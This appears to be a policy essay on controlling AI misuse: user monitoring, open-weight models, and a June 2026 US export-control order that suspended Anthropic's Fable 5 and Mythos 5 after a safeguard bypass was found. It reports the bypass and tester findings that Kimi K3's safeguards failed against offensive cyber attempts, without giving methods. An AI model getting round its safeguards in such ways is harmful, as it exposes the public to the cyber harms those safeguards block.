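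The earlier example of 1,000 buyers, 20 of them misusers, shows when this works well. Suppose monitoring stops 16 misusers after each has done a quarter of the harm they intended, misses the other four, and leads to bans on five honest users. If a misuser's full harm is ten times the benefit B of one honest user, the total loss is

(16 × 2.5B) + (4 × 10B) + 5B = 85B.

That is less than the 122B lost under the list or the 320B lost under the country ban. But if the full harm is 100B, monitoring loses 805B and the country ban only 500B. Monitoring therefore works well against spam or a clumsy influence campaign, where each additional message does a little more harm, but poorly where one answer could do most of the damage, because a later ban does not take the answer back.

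Blocking answers in real time reduces the delay in enforcement. But a classifier that acts on a single request can use only that request's text, so it blocks by topic and loses much of the advantage of judging users by their conduct.

Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. To recognise a pattern over several months, a company has to keep months of conversations, including those in which people discuss their health or legal problems. Governments can then request those conversations. Anthropic reported receiving between 0 and 99 US national security requests in 2024, so it may have received none. A brief personal blog post, *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026), says the company later stopped requiring a formal subpoena before sharing personal users' data with police and adopted a "good faith belief" standard instead. If that is right, Anthropic has more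 discretion over whether to hand over a conversation.

None of this works once users run an open-weight model on their own computers. The developer receives no requests, keeps no logs and has no account to ban. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but British and American testers found that the safeguards in Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. A skilled user can also retrain a downloaded model to refuse less. As open models improve, banning someone from a hosted service prevents less harm because they have a better substitute.

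Monitoring also leaves difficult judgements to private companies. Just Security describes tests in which models from four leading US developers each produced, without jailbreaks, information that US weapons-export rules would probably control. Whether a company may give such an answer can depend on the user's nationality and location, which the user can misrepresent. A company may be liable even if a user tricked its model, but blocking every related topic would make the models much less useful to engineers and researchers. The article says the responsible agencies have issued no authoritative guidance, so each company has to decide how much to block.

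Companies can reach different decisions, so a customer can avoid a limit on military use that exists only in one company's contract by signing with another company. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

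## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government overruled Anthropic's decisions about who could use its two newest models. It first restricted access by nationality, then allowed access for a list of approved organisations, and lifted the controls after 18 days, once Anthropic had changed its safeguards. Lawfare describes the order as the first US use of export controls against a model itself, since earlier controls had targeted the chips used for training.

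### From release to withdrawal

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the findings to the Treasury secretary (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

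At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter, a private notice to a single company that it now needs a licence. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence to export or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times (2026), which reprinted Bloomberg's account. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

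A second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), followed on 26 June. It allowed Anthropic to resume supplying Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time".

Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

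| From | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 | What Anthropic had to know about a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Selected partners | The public | For Mythos, whether the user belonged to a partner |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody | Nationality and location |
| 26 June | US organisations on the government's list | Nobody | Which organisation the user worked for |
| 1 July | The same organisations, with more to follow | The public | Nothing beyond the usual checks |

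The government kept some influence over Mythos after the licence requirement ended. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with officials to bring back its other partners, at home and abroad.

### Two models, one company and most of the world

The order combined all three designs. It bound a single company. It covered two models that officials considered dangerous because they could find and exploit software flaws, but it named the models rather than setting a measurable threshold, so a competitor's model with the same abilities was unaffected. Its main restriction was based on nationality and location.

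The export rules do not count permanent residents as foreign persons, so an Iranian with a green card could have kept using Fable in Ohio, but a Canadian on a work visa could not. The letter also covered exports to any destination, so if using a model counts as an export, an American on holiday in Paris needed a licence too.

The legal basis was much narrower than the restriction. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited section 744.22 of the export regulations, which covers military-intelligence uses and users in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Very few of the roughly 96% of people who live outside the United States work for those countries' intelligence services.

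Officials could defend the gap with the usual argument for regulating by category. A block on China alone would be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer can rent a server in Toronto or recruit somebody with a Canadian passport. But the officer can also steal an American's password, and the order did not address that risk.

Commerce also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the act requires for such controls. They asked Lutnick twelve questions, including what evidence he had of a military-intelligence risk and what would persuade him to lift the order.

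BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said at a hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and that an is-informed letter did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, so a single application to supply Fable to a Canadian bank could have received a wider review than the decision to require licences worldwide.

### Why a rule about foreigners stopped Americans too

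The letter did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company blocked their access because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

An AI company can usually see a customer's internet address, email address and payment card. Anthropic could have used these to block most users abroad within hours. But if, say, 3% of 10 million users with American addresses were foreign persons, Anthropic would have been supplying 300,000 people without a licence and could not have identified them.

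Asking for documents would have taken longer and still left gaps. An ordinary American driving licence does not state the holder's citizenship, and only about half of Americans have a passport. Business customers are also hard to check, because a company that builds Fable into its own product sends Anthropic requests from all its staff and clients through one account. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, told Schneider (2026) in *Emergency Pod* that Anthropic would have had to verify who its end users were to serve the model even inside the United States.

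A category is useful in a rule only if the party applying the rule can tell who belongs to it, however well the category predicts harm. Even if nationality had predicted misuse of Fable very well, Anthropic could not have acted on it that Friday evening, because it could not tell what nationality its users were. Computer makers faced the same problem in the 1990s, when they had to tell Russian civilian buyers from military ones.

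Whether someone can observe a category also depends on the setting. A chip design company in Texas can follow the deemed-export rule because it has its employees' immigration papers. Commerce applied the same idea to a product that, by Anthropic's count, has hundreds of millions of users.

A company that cannot tell which customers it is barred from serving, and faces penalties for serving them, will sensibly refuse everyone, so in practice the order affected even more people than its text covered. The 26 June letter solved this by defining access by organisation, because Anthropic knew which organisation held each Mythos account. The letter also exempted those organisations' foreign employees, so nobody had to check passports. This approach worked for a list of organisations but could not have restored public access to Fable.

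### Is using a model an export?

A Fable user receives neither chips nor weights. To defend the order in court, Commerce would therefore have to say what Anthropic was exporting.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three things the order might control. The first is the model's weights, which fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

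The second is the model's answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. Rozenshtein thinks this reading is arguable. The reading would justify controlling particular answers, but a ban on all foreign use would also need evidence that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous ones.

The third is access to the running model, regardless of use. This is closest to what the letter did, and Rozenshtein thinks it is far from clear that such access is an export. He still considers the legal framework plausible on its face, and more plausible than the Pentagon's case for calling Anthropic a supply chain risk.

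The *Harvard Law Review* essay is more sceptical. The regulations apply to foreigners inside the United States only when there is a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one because it does not reveal the technology. Someone chatting with Fable never sees its weights, architecture or code.

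Commerce would probably answer that competitors can distill Fable from its replies. The essay compares this to ordinary software, which programmers write as source code and a machine translates into object code that people can hardly read. A skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from the object code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. The essay argues that if this possibility does not make object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat a release.

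The comparison is good but not perfect. Distillation was more than a theoretical risk by June 2026, since Anthropic had accused Chinese companies of doing it through thousands of accounts. But a distilled copy has its own weights. The copier gets some of the original's abilities without ever holding the original, so "release" is an awkward word for distillation.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two new claims in the letter: that a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, is a controlled item, and that giving access to it is an export. The law firm notes that BIS's website still had three advisory opinions to the contrary. It also points to the Remote Access Security Act, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had power over remote access.

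The advisory opinions are better evidence than a bill, which legislators sometimes pass just to remove doubt. The opinions are BIS's own reading of its rules, and companies had relied on them for years. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported cyber abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But it calls using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, "without precedent".

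Other laws would not obviously have worked better. The AI Diffusion Rule's unenforced entry for model weights did not mention access. Sanctions law is broader than export law, and the Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services. But the Berman Amendment exempts "informational materials" from sanctions, and these may well include a chatbot's answers.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

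Legion LegalTech, a customer that builds litigation software and has employees in Canada, sued over these questions in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. The start-up asked a judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Rasser reports that Legion told the court the loss of Fable was making the business less viable.

Legion argued that no statute authorised the order. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political importance. The Supreme Court's February ruling against President Trump's emergency tariffs had made that doctrine central to disputes about executive power. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual law on court review of agency actions, so a challenger has a better chance arguing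 that Commerce lacked the power to act than that it used its power carelessly.

Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and no ruling in the case had become public by early December. A court may find there is nothing left to decide. Legion could reply that the government can send another such letter at any time. Lutnick reserved the right to do so on 26 June, which would help Legion's argument. Until a court rules, a company that receives a similar letter will almost certainly obey it, even though its legality is doubtful, because disobeying could bring criminal penalties.

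The November rule from BIS does not settle the matter, because it covers remote access to chips and not to models.

### What the government feared, and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's letter warned of an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them by diversion, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said publicly that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a serious bypass, which he linked to the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and had used export controls only after the company refused. A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*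 (Lawrence, 2026) also blamed the company's response.

Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He said evaluating models was the job of another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Tech Policy Press mentions another possible motive, a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

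Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. According to Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a Washington policy institute, the company also said the government gave it a 90-minute ultimatum and never genuinely sought its cooperation. Anthropic disputed the danger too, saying that the technique exposed only routine defensive work and none of the abilities peculiar to Mythos. It tested older and weaker models, including some from competitors, and reported that they could do the same things.

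Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but it named the models it tested, so others could check the claim. The government has not published its evaluation. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request, also concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity. The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic's account of what this bypass achieved. If weaker models were as useful to an attacker, the substitute share *s* in the earlier formula was close to 1, and withdrawing Fable prevented very little harm.

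But officials had to decide before most of that evidence existed. Fable and Mythos are the same model, and Anthropic describes Mythos as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept those abilities from the public, so an official who learned that some of them had failed could reasonably wonder whether the rest would hold.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often, so the settlement inconvenienced ordinary users.

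The two sides had no shared scale for rating how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much effort an attacker needs and how easily others could find the method. On the first two measures, the June bypass would score low by Anthropic's account and high by Sacks's.

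### One company among several

The order came while Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Department of War over military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable cyber abilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce often sends such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but says it is unclear why Commerce singled out Anthropic here. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that governments can use limits on access as political leverage over a company.

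Some evidence suggests that the motive was not purely personal. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 that month, so officials were evidently worried about powerful models in general. But they negotiated with OpenAI before it launched the model, whereas Anthropic received an order three days after its own launch.

Hostility and a real security concern may both have contributed to the order, and it is hard to tell how much each mattered because the letter was private. A published threshold would have shown whether Commerce treated similar models alike. Rasser also objects that the process began with a private report from a company that both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, an objection that holds whether or not the order was retaliation.

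### Users in allied countries

The first letter made no exception for allies. The second helped mainly American organisations, so Glasswing partners in allied countries waited longer for a tool they had been using to find flaws in their own systems. McGuire noted that Canadians could not use the models, while gaps in the chip rules meant the chips that run them could still reach China.

Woodward and Rogoyski call the United States and China "producer states" and all other countries "dependent states", though some of these depend on the two producers more than others do. Businesses in dependent states that had built the models into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks, usually with no claim under their contracts. Their contingency plans had assumed that a supplier might fail, but this supplier was working normally and was forbidden by law to help them. The French president warned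 that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight.

A dependent state could try to develop its own leading models, but Woodward and Rogoyski think this is unrealistic for nearly all such states. The cost of developing these models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, so a country that matched the leaders today would have to spend 8 to 43 times as much to match them again in three years. Two countries also control about 90% of the relevant computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend more modest kinds of independence, such as running models on domestic servers and pooling resources with neighbours.

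They compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny civilian GPS in a crisis, and Europe built Galileo even though the two were allies. The comparison helps explain why promises may not reassure anyone, but Galileo was a single large project with a fairly stable goal, whereas a European rival to Fable would need replacing every few months.

Open-weight models are the cheaper backup, and many of the best are Chinese. A second CEPA article says European and Asian customers are already looking for less erratic suppliers. That is plausible, but neither this article nor the other commentaries count the customers who have left. Woodward and Rogoyski also caution that Beijing could restrict its companies' future models. They say the security exposure lies mostly in the future, since basic failings still explain most successful break-ins.

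### The case for an emergency power

Several critics of the order, including Anthropic, want the government to keep the ability to stop a dangerous model quickly. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe deployments, provided a statute made the process transparent, fair and technically grounded. McGuire called the risks real but the method ad hoc. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) argues that without such a law, officials will keep stretching export controls and supply-chain designations to fill the gap.

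Rasser proposes the most detailed replacement. A new agency would review leading models for 30 days before release. If a credible, acute threat emerged later, the agency could conduct a 72-hour emergency review and then order a temporary remedy. Independent experts would have to validate the finding, and the agency would have to publish a written decision within 30 days or the order would lapse. For a narrow bypass, the agency might require only a repair and closer monitoring. It would reserve shutdowns for the worst cases.

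Officials with weak evidence can justify a short shutdown more easily than an open-ended one. Suppose a shutdown costs *C* a day and, if the feared danger is real, prevents harm of 1,000*C*. Closing the model for 18 days is worthwhile only if the chance of real danger exceeds 1.8%, compared with 0.3% for three days. Officials may know very little on the first evening, but they should know more by the third day.

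Rasser argues that 72 hours is enough time to assess a leading model because the agency would be checking one specific claim against tests it had already run before release. That is reasonable if the agency has enough people. CAISI has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024. An agency that size could easily miss its deadlines, and under Rasser's rules even a justified order would then expire.

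### What replaced the letter

In July Kessler named President Trump's executive order of 2 June as the current framework. Under it, developers can give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted early users. Asked what would make the next company come forward, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The scheme is formally voluntary, but the June letter showed that a company outside it may face a similar order. Joining may not prevent one, since Anthropic says it worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards before launch.

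Anthropic has promised earlier access for government testers, quick reports of serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research. These commitments give officials information they lacked on 12 June. But they bind only Anthropic and do not specify what finding would lead the government to block a release.

The rules of the review are still not public. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to release them. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the result in October as a de facto licensing system, and it remained unclear which models the system covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Foreign customers therefore cannot tell in advance which products Washington might withdraw.

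Hess also reports that the framework exempts US companies' open-weight models. Anthropic could switch Fable off within hours because every request passed through systems it controlled. Commerce cannot recall published weights, so a review could prevent access to an open model only if it took place before release. McGuire said that, by the logic of the June order, he could not see how the government could permit an open model as capable as Mythos.
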